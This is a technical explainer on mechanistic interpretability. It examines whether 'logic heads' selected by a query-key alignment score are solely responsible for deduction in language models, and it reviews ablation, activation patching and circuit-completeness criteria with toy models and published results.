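# Whether selected attention heads are the only components behind a model's logical inference

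## Attention heads, interventions and the question

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's parts produce its behavior. In language models, much of this work concerns attention heads, which carry information from earlier words of a text to later ones. A large model has thousands of heads, and researchers often try to trace a skill, such as logical deduction, to a handful of them.

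In *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025) ranked attention heads by how well an internal vector at the answer aligns with another at the end of the statement being judged. They called some of the best ones "logic heads", but wrote that they do not claim these are the only heads responsible for logical inference in the model. It remains open whether any selection of this kind could support that claim.

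"Logical inference" here refers to a narrow task in which the model gets a few premises and a candidate conclusion and has to choose the answer that follows. One short prompt is "Every jompus is opaque. Polly is a jompus. Statement: Polly is opaque. Answer:", and the right continuation is "true". Since "jompus" is an invented word, the model can't have learned in training whether jompuses are opaque and has to get this from the prompt. But it doesn't have to write out a proof, and it could answer this prompt correctly just by detecting that "opaque" occurs in a premise and in the statement, with no "not" anywhere. Irrelevant premises, such as "Every yumpus is not opaque", make that shortcut less reliable, but the experimenter still observes only a choice between two words on a particular set of prompts.

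### From prompt to answer

A transformer, the type of network behind these models, first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains several attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that appears in many interpretability papers, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, 144 in total.

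Most later work rests on a way of looking at this architecture that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, set out. Heads and MLP layers don't overwrite the vector at a position; they add to it. The running sum is the residual stream. At the last position $n$ of the prompt, after $L$ layers of $H$ heads each, it comes to

$$r_n = e_n + \sum_{l=1}^{L}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{head}^{l,h}_n + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \text{MLP}^{l}_n$$

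where $e_n$ is the vector the token started with. The model then compares $r_n$ with a stored vector $u_t$ for every token $t$ in its vocabulary. The dot product $r_n \cdot u_t$ is that token's logit, its raw score, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

Because $r_n$ is a sum, each logit is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) shows that the logit of "true" splits into one term per head, one per MLP layer and one for the starting vector. The size of these terms is an unreliable measure of which heads are responsible for the answer, mainly because a head can affect the answer indirectly, by adding something to the residual stream that a later head uses. The earlier head's own term may then be close to zero, even if the answer depends heavily on it. A lesser problem is that a normalisation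 step rescales the whole vector just before the comparison, so the terms are exact only for a fixed scaling factor.

Inside a head there are two separate operations. At each position $i$ the head computes a query vector $q_i$ from the residual stream, and at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ it computes a key vector $k_j$. Their dot products, scaled by the square root of the vectors' length $d$ and put through a softmax, give the attention weights:

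$$a_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

The head also computes a value vector $v_j$ at each of those positions. It adds the values up in proportion to the weights and multiplies the total by an output matrix $W_O$, which puts the result back into the format of the residual stream:

$$\text{head}_i = \Big(\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j\Big) W_O$$

So queries and keys determine where a head gets information, while what it moves depends on the values and the output matrix. In the jompus prompt, a head at the second "jompus" whose query matches the keys in the first sentence could move "opaque" into the sentence about Polly. An MLP layer could not do this because it has access to only one position, but it could combine "jompus" and "opaque" once both were at that position. Experiments are needed to determine whether any real model works this way.

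### Scoring the answer

Experimenters usually measure how strongly a model favors the right answer by the logit difference, which here is the logit of "true" minus the logit of "false". *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) used this measure to study indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In one example of the task, a sentence introduces Mary and John together and later breaks off at "John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". Over 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong name, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. Yet the right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also gave probability to other words, which the logit difference leaves out.

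The metric also leaves out every component that raises both candidates equally. A head may be the reason the model replies with "true" or "false" at all, rather than with "Polly" or a line break, and still score zero. One could argue about whether such a head takes part in the inference, but using this metric assumes that it doesn't.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, favour the logit difference over other metrics, partly because it is close to linear in what each component adds. They warn that it can improve only because the wrong answer's logit fell. If the model initially gives the wrong answer the higher logit, an intervention that damages the model indiscriminately will shrink the gap between the two logits and look like a repair. They advise checking the separate logits too.

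### Taking a component out

The obvious test of a head is to remove it and measure the change in the logit difference. Researchers call this ablation. Later layers still take a vector from that head as input, so the experimenter has to supply a replacement. Zero ablation uses zeros, mean ablation uses the head's average output over some set of prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on one other prompt.

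Wang and colleagues object that zero is an arbitrary replacement for a head's output, since later parts of the network may rely on the head's typical output as a constant offset. They used averages instead, but the choice of sentences to average over matters. An average over IOI sentences would still carry the information that one name occurs twice, which is a large part of what the model needs to solve the task, so they averaged over sentences with three different names. The same problem arises for deduction. If a head's output is averaged over jompus prompts whose answer is always "true", the replacement may still push the model towards "true".

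Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two kinds of damage from ablation. Deletion is the loss of information about the prompt, which is what the experimenter wants to measure. Spoofing is damage from the replacement itself, which may resemble the head's output on a different prompt or clash with the rest of the network's activity in a way that never came up in training. To separate the two, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. On IOI in GPT-2 small, for the median component, that constant caused 11% of the loss caused by zeros, 33% of the loss caused by the mean and 18% of the loss caused by resampling. None of the four replacements contains any information about the current prompt, so Li and Janson argue that the extra loss from the other three is all spoofing. If that is right, ranking heads by zero ablation largely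 measures how much the zeros themselves disrupt the network.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) puts the replacements on a single scale. It studied true/false verdicts on factual statements in four models, pairing each statement with a partner that has the opposite answer. A component's dose is +1 at its normal value, −1 at its value on the partner prompt, and 0 at the midpoint, where it no longer distinguishes the two. If a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, replacing it with the average, 3, gives a dose of 0 on both. Replacing it with zero gives −3 on the true statement, well past full inversion, and +3 on the false one, which triples the neuron's signal instead of removing it. The dose from a resampled value depends on the other prompt, and if that prompt has the same answer, very little may change.

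The choice of replacement value matters even more when an experimenter replaces nearly every component. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) describes a test that keeps only the proposed circuit (the components offered as the explanation of the behaviour) and replaces the rest. The model's prediction survived in 33% of cases with zeros and in 3% with resampled values. Zeros make the circuit look better than it is because some components outside it lower the answer's logit. Replacing them with zeros removes this effect, and the logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

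### Patching in both directions

Activation patching makes the replacement more deliberate. The recipe in Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, takes three runs. First the model processes a clean prompt, such as the jompus one, while the experimenter saves the output of every component. Then it processes a corrupted prompt, say with "No jompus is opaque" as the first premise, so that the answer becomes "false". On the third run it processes the corrupted prompt again, but with one component's output overwritten by the saved clean version. With LD for the logit difference between "true" and "false", the effect of the patch is

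$$\frac{LD_{\text{patched}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

which is 0 if the patch did nothing and 1 if it fully restored the clean preference.

One can also do the reverse and insert a corrupted output into the clean run to see what breaks. This is resample ablation with a carefully chosen second prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda call this noising and the restoring direction denoising, and they stress that the two are not symmetric. Suppose one head supplies the rule about jompuses, another supplies the fact that Polly is a jompus, and a third component needs both. If the corrupted prompt spoils both premises, restoring either head alone achieves nothing because the other premise is still wrong, but breaking either head in the clean run ruins the answer. If the two heads instead supply the same fact and the third component needs only one copy, breaking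 one head has no effect, so a noising search that tests one head at a time would miss both.

Denoising can also mislead. A component's saved output from the clean run was computed using clean input from every earlier layer. If patching in that output restores "true", the output carries the answer, but the deduction may have taken place several layers earlier.

Patching also finds only the components that respond to the difference between the two prompts. Changing "Every" to "No" should expose those that carry the sign of the rule. But a head that matches the "jompus" in one premise to the "jompus" in the other does the same thing on both prompts, so it will not show up. Zhang and Nanda compared two ways of corrupting IOI sentences, swapping one name for another and adding random noise to the name's vector, and found that the two methods picked out different sets of heads whichever metric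 they used. With logit difference as the metric, each method detected one of the three heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as copying the right name into the output.

In ordinary patching the change spreads through everything downstream. Path patching, which Wang and colleagues introduced, confines it to chosen routes, so that an experimenter can ask whether one head affects another directly or only through some third component. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, put it in general form. Take a network with two layer functions, $f_0$ and $f_1$, each of which adds its result to a running sum. Its output is $f_1(f_0(x) + x) + f_0(x) + x$. Now give every occurrence of the input its own label:

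$$f_1(f_0(x_3) + x_2) + f_0(x_1) + x_0$$

Each label marks one route from input to output. Feeding a different prompt into $x_3$ while leaving the other three routes unchanged tests whether $f_1$ uses the output of $f_0$. Researchers still have to decide which paths count as direct. Wang and colleagues allowed a direct path between two heads to pass through MLP layers but not through other heads, so some of the effect they attribute to a connection between heads may come from the MLP layers in between.

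### Heads, layers and connections

A claim about which components are responsible for a behavior depends on whether the units are heads, layers or connections. The choice of unit also affects how sparse a circuit looks. Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) has 26 heads, which is 18% of the heads in GPT-2 small. They count it as 1.1% of the model because they count each head separately at each token position.

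Connections are the most demanding unit. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a standard account of how a small two-layer model continues a repeated phrase. In this account, one head marks each token with the token before it, and heads in the next layer use these marks to find what followed the current token earlier in the text. The researchers described the account as a set of paths and replaced the input to every other path into the later heads. The account explained 28% of the later heads' effect. A revised version, which mainly added paths through other first-layer heads, explained 49%. Someone could therefore have identified the important heads correctly and still been wrong about most of what fed into them.

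If a single head were the only one responsible for a deduction, its layer would be the only attention layer responsible. But showing that one layer is responsible doesn't establish which of its heads are, or whether its MLP layer is. A claim about heads may not cover MLP layers. Wang and colleagues left the MLP layers running throughout, so they selected their 26 heads only from the model's attention heads, not from all its components.

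## What sufficient, necessary and complete mean for a set of heads

Suppose a selection method has picked out a few heads for the jompus task. A researcher could claim five different things about them, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest:

- The heads predict the answer. Their internal vectors differ depending on whether "true" or "false" is right.
- The heads contribute to the answer. Changing their output changes the logit difference, at least in some state of the rest of the model.
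- The heads are necessary. The model does worse when an experimenter removes them.
- The heads are sufficient. The model still does the task when only these heads carry information about it, with stated parts of the model (often the MLP layers) left running.
- The heads are exclusively responsible. No component outside the set contributes.

The order is only rough. A head can be necessary without predicting the answer. For example, a head that matches the two occurrences of "jompus" would do the same thing whether the answer is "true" or "false". Necessity and sufficiency don't imply each other, as Heimersheim and Nanda stress. Exclusive responsibility implies both, at least for the set as a whole. If nothing outside the set contributes, the set alone should do as well as the full model, and removing it should eliminate the behavior. An experiment can therefore refute exclusive responsibility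 by showing that the set alone does worse than the full model or that some of the behavior remains without it. But a set can pass both tests and still not be exclusively responsible.

Prediction gives the least support. Researchers often test for it by training a probe, a small classifier, on a component's internal vectors. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, caution that a successful probe indicates a correlation, not a causal relation. A late head could hold a copy of an answer that other components had computed. If no later component used the copy, the head would predict the answer perfectly, but removing the head would not change the model's output. The claim that a head contributes to the answer is causal, but it doesn't specify how many other components also contribute.

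The claim that only these heads do logic is also different from the claim that these heads do only logic. A head that copies a property out of a premise could be the only head involved in the jompus task and still help the model answer questions about recipes. Or a head could do nothing but deduction, alongside a dozen others that do the same. Testing the first claim requires intervening on other components during the same task, while testing the second requires intervening on the same heads during other tasks. Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, describe the heads they found as "particularly important for, but not exclusive to, deductive reasoning", because removing them also lowered scores on a general-knowledge test. They use "exclusive" to describe heads that serve no other task, whereas the disclaimer in the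 query–key score study is about which heads contribute to the task being studied.

### Toy models with two heads

Three toy models help show why necessity and sufficiency don't establish exclusive responsibility. Each has two heads, A and B, and a logit difference of 4 when intact and 0 when both heads are removed. In the OR model, either head alone produces the full 4, perhaps because both copy the same premise. In the AND model, the answer requires both heads because one supplies the rule about jompuses and the other supplies the fact that Polly is a jompus. In the SUM model, A adds 3 and B adds 1.

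| Toy model | Intact | Keeping only A | Removing only A |
|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| SUM | 4 | 3 | 1 |

Keeping only A tests whether it is sufficient, and removing only A tests whether it is necessary. A and B are each fully sufficient in the OR model and each necessary in the AND model. In the SUM model, A falls somewhat short on both tests, by the amount B contributes.

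A head can pass both tests perfectly without being the only component responsible. A doesn't do so in any of the three models, but it does in a model with an added MLP layer. There, A moves "opaque" to the last position, the MLP layer turns it into a push towards "true", and B does nothing. The experimenter keeps or removes only heads and leaves the MLP layer running throughout. Keeping only A gives a logit difference of 4 and removing only A gives 0, so A passes both tests. But removing the MLP layer would also bring the logit difference down to 0, so the tests show only that A is the only *head* responsible.

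### Scores for patching experiments

With real models, experimenters usually express the two tests as scores between a clean run and a corrupted one. For a head $h$, Nguyen and colleagues define

$$\text{Suff}(h) = \frac{LD_{\text{restored}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}} \qquad \text{Nec}(h) = \frac{LD_{\text{broken}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}{LD_{\text{clean}} - LD_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

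$LD_{\text{restored}}$ is the logit difference on the corrupted prompt with the head's clean output inserted (denoising), and $LD_{\text{broken}}$ is the logit difference on the clean prompt with the head's corrupted output inserted (noising). The sufficiency score is the same as Zhang and Nanda's patching formula. A *lower* necessity score means that the head is more necessary. The score is 0 if breaking the head fully produces the model's corrupted behavior and 1 if breaking it has no effect. Nguyen and colleagues discard prompt pairs whose denominator is below 0.5 when they rank heads by sufficiency, since dividing by a number close to zero would let a few pairs dominate the average.

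If the corrupted logit difference in the toy models is 0, A has a sufficiency score of 1 in the OR model, 0 in the AND model and 0.75 in the SUM model. Its necessity scores are 1, 0 and 0.25. Each score is the corresponding table entry divided by 4.

The match with the table holds only because the two heads work in parallel. When one component feeds another, a high sufficiency score is much easier to get. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by promoting "Prize". Inserting the neuron's clean output into a run on random words restores "Prize", so the neuron scores 1 for sufficiency. But that clean output already depends on the head, and breaking the head in the clean run destroys the answer. Heimersheim and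 Nanda conclude that denoising identifies a cross-section of a circuit, a set of components that all the relevant information passes through at some stage, rather than the whole circuit.

A stricter test keeps only the neuron and replaces everything else, including the head. The neuron would then receive no information about "Nobel" and would fail the test. So whether a set of heads counts as sufficient can depend on whether the earlier layers ran on clean input.

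### Faithful, complete and minimal

Wang and colleagues based their three criteria on the stricter test. For a circuit $C$ in a model $M$, $F(C)$ is the average logit difference over the task's prompts when they replace every head outside $C$ with its mean output. $F(M)$ is the same average for the whole model.

Faithfulness requires $|F(M) - F(C)|$ to be small. For their own circuit it was 13% of $F(M)$. This measure compares two averages, so a circuit that did too well on half the prompts and too badly on the other half could still look faithful. More importantly, several circuits can be equally faithful. In the OR model, $\{A\}$, $\{B\}$ and $\{A, B\}$ all score a perfect 0. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) makes the same point about real circuits and adds that a faithful and complete circuit should be relatively unique.

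Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay alike under damage. To test this, one removes some set $K$ of the circuit's components from both and compares the results:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

This difference is the incompleteness score, where $C \setminus K$ is the circuit without the components in $K$. For a complete circuit, the score is low for every choice of $K$. Wang and colleagues motivate this with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and combines their outputs with an OR. Either circuit alone is faithful. But if $C$ is one of them and $K$ is all of $C$, the score is large, because the model can still do the task using the other circuit while nothing remains of $C$.

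The circuit $\{A\}$ has only two subsets, the empty set and $\{A\}$. When $K$ is empty, the score is the same as the faithfulness score. When $K = \{A\}$, the score compares a model without either head to a model that still has B. The table also includes the model with the MLP layer and a model with a third head D, where A adds 4, B adds 2 and D subtracts 2.

| Toy model | Score of {A}, K empty | Score of {A}, K = {A} | Largest score |
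|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| AND | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| SUM | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A with an untouched MLP layer | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A with B and D cancelling | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The completeness test detects the missing head in all three of the original models. It does not detect the MLP layer, because that layer was never a candidate for removal and runs in both the circuit and the full model. The same limit applies to Wang and colleagues' circuit, since they left the MLP layers running.

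The cancelling heads are a more awkward case because B and D are both attention heads. Removing B alone would lower the logit difference from 4 to 2, and removing D alone would raise it to 6, so both contribute. But the definition only removes parts of $C$. The heads outside $C$ are either all present or all absent, and together they add nothing. A circuit can therefore score perfectly for every $K$ and still leave out heads that affect the answer. Exact cancellation is an artificial assumption, but Wang and colleagues did find heads in GPT-2 small that work against the right answer. Heimersheim and Nanda regard such heads as an unsolved problem for judging circuits, since a circuit with half of the helpful heads and none of the harmful ones can seem to recover the model's full performance.

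Completeness alone would also be trivial to achieve, because the set of all heads is always complete. Minimality excludes this by requiring every component $v$ in the circuit to matter in some situation. For each $v$ there must be a set $K$ of other circuit components for which

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. In the OR model, removing A from $\{A, B\}$ has no effect at first, but once B is gone it costs the full 4. With $K = \{B\}$, then, A passes, and by the same reasoning so does B. In the MLP model B scores 0 whatever one removes first, so it doesn't belong in the circuit. Minimality is thus a check for heads that a circuit includes unnecessarily. It can't reveal any that the circuit lacks.

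### A weaker test with the same name

The survey by Rai and colleagues follows Wang and colleagues in calling a circuit complete if it includes all the components that the model uses for the behavior. Many recent papers instead call a circuit complete if removing it makes performance collapse. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) accepts the original idea but objects to how Wang and colleagues put it into practice, and measures how well everything outside the circuit does the task. One reason for the change is that a large circuit has far too many subsets $K$ to test them all, and a small sample may miss the worst one.

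Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, give the newer version as a formula. With $\overline{C}$ for the complement of the circuit, $\varnothing$ for a model in which they have replaced every candidate component by its mean, and $m$ for the average logit difference,

$$\text{Completeness}(C) = \frac{m(\overline{C}) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

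The ideal value is 0. Their faithfulness score has $m(C)$ in place of $m(\overline{C})$ and an ideal value of 1.

This completeness score has the same form as the necessity score above, but it uses a whole set instead of one head and a different baseline. A circuit that scores well is collectively necessary, but it may not include every component that takes part. In the AND model, $\{A\}$ gets a perfect 0 because removing A removes the answer, even though A can't produce any of it without B. Wang and colleagues' definition gives $\{A\}$ the worst possible score for the same model. The newer test detects that B is missing in the OR and SUM models, where $\{A\}$ scores 1 and 0.25 respectively.

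Even excellent scores on both faithfulness and the newer completeness measure don't show that the selected components are the only ones responsible. Arora and colleagues studied subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta, and found that about 200 MLP neurons reached near-perfect faithfulness and completeness on average over four types of sentence. One type has the form "The secretaries near the cars", where the verb has to agree with "secretaries". Attention heads must be involved, because only they can carry the information that "secretaries" is plural from that word to the last position. The test didn't reveal this because its candidates were neurons and the heads kept running, which reverses the roles in the MLP toy model.

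Scores also fall short of the ideal in ways that are easy to miss. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained a small language model on children's stories and looked for the neurons behind its prediction of "eat" after "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Eleven neurons alone gave "eat" 95% of its usual probability. With those eleven set to zero, the model still gave it 20% of that probability, so other components also supported the word. Both measures are ratios of probabilities, not logit differences. Korznikov and colleagues note that the first, faithfulness, can exceed 1 if the neurons outside the circuit suppress the answer on balance.

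### What one-at-a-time patching misses

The tests described so far apply to a circuit that has already been identified. In practice, researchers first have to find the heads, usually by intervening on one component at a time, and how the components combine affects which ones they find.

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the common idea that a cause is something without which the effect would not have happened. In an example he borrows from philosophy, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so by this standard neither rock caused it to break. Noising one head at a time in the OR model likewise misses both A and B. Denoising finds both heads in the OR model but, as noted earlier, misses both in the AND model. In the SUM model, noising and denoising each find both heads.

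In a variant of the example, Suzy's rock arrives first and Billy's flies through empty air. Backup heads work in a similar way, doing little until someone removes the heads that normally do the job. A model in which B is a backup for A would have the same row in the first table as the OR model. It is debatable whether B is then partly responsible for the intact model's answer, since it does nothing in an ordinary run. But B counts as missing from $\{A\}$ under Wang and colleagues' completeness criterion, because the model still works once A is gone, and also under the broad definition of contribution at the start of this section. Someone who claims exclusive responsibility could reasonably mean only the ordinary run, but would have to say so. Mueller points out that a backup is easier to find than a simultaneous cause, because one can remove the heads already discovered and see which others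 now have an effect.

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends this analysis to whole search methods. It treats a circuit as a set of connections between components and sorts the connections into AND, OR and ADDER gates, where ADDER gates correspond to the SUM gates in the toy models. The paper shows that noising can recover all the connections of AND and ADDER gates but not all those of OR gates, while denoising can recover all the connections of OR and ADDER gates but not all those of AND gates.

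Search methods differ in how much they miss. ACDC, a greedy method, tests the connections in turn and permanently removes any that barely matter. At an OR gate, it removes the first input it tests and keeps the other, which is now indispensable, so the result depends on the order of the search. Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep by optimising them all together. It also tends to keep one input of an OR gate, and which one depends on the starting values. EAP uses gradients to estimate the effect of each connection while all the others remain in place, and it finds neither input. Chen and colleagues confirmed this in a one-layer transformer with two heads that each output 1. There, $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ is an AND gate and $1 - \text{ReLU}(1 - x)$ is an OR gate, where $x$ is the sum of the two outputs and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

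Ranking heads by their individual patching effects has the same weakness as EAP, because each score measures one head's effect with the others left unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, rank heads by their sufficiency scores, so two heads that are useless without each other could both rank near the bottom.

Chen and colleagues also derive the smallest circuit that would pass each test. Faithfulness requires every AND and ADDER connection, but only one connection from each OR gate. Completeness, which they define as collapse on removal, requires every OR and ADDER connection, but only one from each AND gate. A circuit that passes both tests perfectly must therefore contain every connection of every gate. This is the best theoretical argument that faithfulness and collapse together could establish exclusive responsibility. It assumes that the model consists entirely of such gates,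 that every component can be removed, and that no component cancels another. The last two toy models break those conditions.

Chen and colleagues looked for all three types of gate in GPT-2 small by running ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning with both noising and denoising. They labelled a connection AND if only noising found it, OR if only denoising did, and ADDER if both did. They then checked the labels on the indirect object task by removing one or two connections into the same component. Removing two AND connections did little more damage than removing one. Removing a single OR connection had little effect, and removing two ADDER connections did much more damage than removing one.

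They compared circuits from the combined search with noising-only circuits of the same size, from 100 to 5,000 connections, on the indirect object task and two others. The other tasks were completing a range of years with a later year and choosing the right pronoun, such as "themselves" after "Many girls insulted". Removing the combined circuits hurt performance more, as the theory predicts. The combined circuits also varied less between searches with different random seeds. For 1,000-connection circuits on the indirect object task, two noising-only circuits from Edge Pruning differed in about 90 more connections, on average, than two combined ones. The gap was about 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. Part of what a noising-only search returns therefore depends on the random seed, which matters for anyone who wants to call a particular set of components *the* circuit.

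The gates also fit what Wang and colleagues found about individual heads. In the ACDC circuit for the indirect object task, the connections into an OR gate came almost entirely from heads with the same function, which suggests that these heads are interchangeable. AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. For instance, the heads that detect a repeated name by looking at what followed it earlier needed input both from heads that mark each token with the one before it and from heads that look for duplicates.

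If the noising search returns more connections than the denoising search, some ADDER connections will be mislabelled as AND, and if it returns fewer, some connections will be mislabelled as OR. Chen and colleagues dealt with this by assuming that the labels are most accurate when the two circuits are the same size. They also acknowledge that the combined circuits are no more faithful than the ordinary ones, so it is hard to show directly that the combined circuits are better.

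It is unclear how common pure OR gates are. Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet shown truly simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model, and that several causes of one effect usually add up, so each has a measurable share. Chen and colleagues found OR connections in a small model, which may be a counterexample, but they also found that ADDER gates contributed most to the output. If most heads do combine by addition, single-component patching can detect nearly all of them, and heads are often left out of the reported set because their effects fall below a threshold. Mueller notes that researchers measure effects on a continuous scale and then keep only the components above some threshold. In the SUM model, a threshold of 2 would leave A as the only head, although B supplies a quarter of the answer.

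The choice of target can similarly exclude components. Mueller re-examined a published circuit that explains how Pythia 70M, a very small language model, continues numbered lists. The circuit included a unit in the fourth layer that promotes the next item in a sequence, but none of the components that feed into it. When he repeated the search with that unit's activity as the target instead of the model's final answer, he found a chain of earlier units. Some detected particular numbers, some detected sequences of numbers, and others detected increasing sequences. The original search had excluded these units because it measured effects only on the final answer.

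## Heads selected by the query–key score

Of the claims one could make about a head, the query–key score supports the weakest, that the head predicts the answer. For premises $c$, a statement $s$ and a candidate answer $a$, Tulchinskii and colleagues define the score of head $h$ in layer $l$ as

$$S^{(l,h)}(c,s,a) = q_a^{(l,h)} \cdot k_s^{(l,h)}$$

where $q_a$ is the head's query at the answer token, "true" or "false", and $k_s$ is its key at the line break right after the statement. The head's prediction is whichever answer scores higher. A single forward pass gives the scores of every head, whereas patching needs a new run for each one.

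The score resembles an attention weight but differs in two ways. Most current models rotate queries and keys by an amount that depends on their positions before comparing them, whereas the score uses the unrotated vectors. It also skips the softmax, which divides the head's attention among the earlier tokens. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), who introduced the score in *Listening to the Wise Few*, a study of multiple-choice questions, point out that the token with the highest score need not get the most attention. A head could therefore score well on the jompus task while hardly attending to the end of the statement.

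The multiple-choice version of the score takes its query from the last token of the prompt, where the model picks an answer, and has a separate key for each option. A high-scoring head could attend to the right option and copy its letter to the output. In the true/false version, both answers share one key, and the queries come from the answer tokens, one position after the model has made its choice. Information in these models never flows to earlier positions, so nothing a head does at the answer token can have influenced that answer. The same head is also active at the last token of the prompt, with a different query, and may well help there, but the true/false score doesn't measure what it does at that position.

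### Accuracy against the model's own answers

Tulchinskii and colleagues selected their heads on ProntoQA-OOD, a set of synthetic puzzles about invented categories such as the jompus. Some puzzles use only modus ponens, applied one to five times, a number called the puzzle's depth. For example, every jompus is opaque and Polly is a jompus, so Polly is opaque. Others combine six rules, including proof by contradiction. A third group has depth 1 but adds one to five irrelevant premises, or distractors. The researchers used equal numbers of statements with and without "not", and paired each statement with its negation so that half the answers are "true".

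For each setup they picked the head with the best accuracy on 600 calibration examples and tested it on at least 1,000 others. The baseline was the model's own choice, meaning whichever of the two words it gave the higher probability, without worked examples in the prompt. The models had 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. These are some of the results for modus ponens, in percent:

| Model | Best head, depth 1 | Model, depth 1 | Best head, depth 5 | Model, depth 5 |
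|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 88.9 | 67.7 | 84.4 | 60.7 |
| Llama 3 8B base | 90.9 | 86.3 | 82.2 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B base | 89.1 | 59.4 | 68.5 | 72.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 98.8 | 98.4 | 86.8 | 87.8 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.2 | 85.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.9 | 100.0 | 99.4 | 97.6 |

The abstract reports a gain of up to 14% over the model's own answers. The full results include losses of up to about 4 points and several gains far above 14. They also contain at least one apparent copying error. Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct has the same figures, to the fourth decimal, for one to five distractors as for depths one to five.

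The largest gains count against the claim that the model relies on the selected head. In Llama 3.1 8B base at depth 1, one head is right 89% of the time and the model 59%. If the model's answer depended mainly on that head, the model should be right far more often. But the gap could have more mundane causes. The head had the benefit of 600 labelled examples, while the model had none. A model strongly biased towards one of the two words could also use the head well and still score close to 50%. In the multiple-choice study, a few worked examples in the prompt narrowed the gap on some datasets, so the answer format caused part of the gap there.

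### The best of a thousand heads

Llama 3 8B has 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 in all. Anyone who tests that many heads and keeps the best will find one that looks better than chance, even if none of them carries any information. The accuracy of an uninformative head on 600 balanced examples varies around 50% with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.25/600}$, about 2 percentage points. The highest of 1,000 independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the best head would score about

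$$0.5 + 3.24\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{600}} \approx 0.566$$

or 56–57%. About one time in twenty it would exceed 58%. Heads in the same model are not independent, which lowers the figure. The examples aren't independent either, because they come in pairs of a statement and its negation. If a head always got both members of a pair right or both wrong, there would really be only 300 examples, and the best head would reach about 59%.

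The best heads on modus ponens score far above this, so chance can't explain their scores, even with many heads to choose from. Testing on fresh examples also removes the inflation, since an uninformative head that scored well by chance on the calibration set would fall back to about 50%. Fresh examples don't make the ranking precise, though, because the measured accuracy of a head whose true accuracy is 90% will vary by about 1.2 points between calibration sets of this size. When several heads are that close together, chance partly determines which make the top ten.

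Fresh examples also don't help if the calibration and test puzzles share a surface cue. Tulchinskii and colleagues warn that careless calibration data can select heads that exploit the phrasing of a question instead of its logic, and they recommend at least 400 balanced questions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a related example. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which a standard analysis found regions of a dead salmon's brain that seemed to respond to photographs of people. The paper describes a similar result with BERT, an older language model, using random weights. A probe on the model's internal vectors still predicted, with better than chance accuracy, whether held-out sentences from film reviews were positive. The random network had learned nothing about sentiment, but its vectors still depended on the words in the review.

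As a remedy, it proposes running the same analysis on networks with the same architecture but random weights. Twenty such networks are enough for a significance level just below 0.05. For the query–key score, this would show how much of a head's accuracy comes from the wording of the puzzles alone. Tulchinskii and colleagues instead compared their heads with the trained model's answers, which does not measure the effect of wording.

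### Transfer to other puzzles

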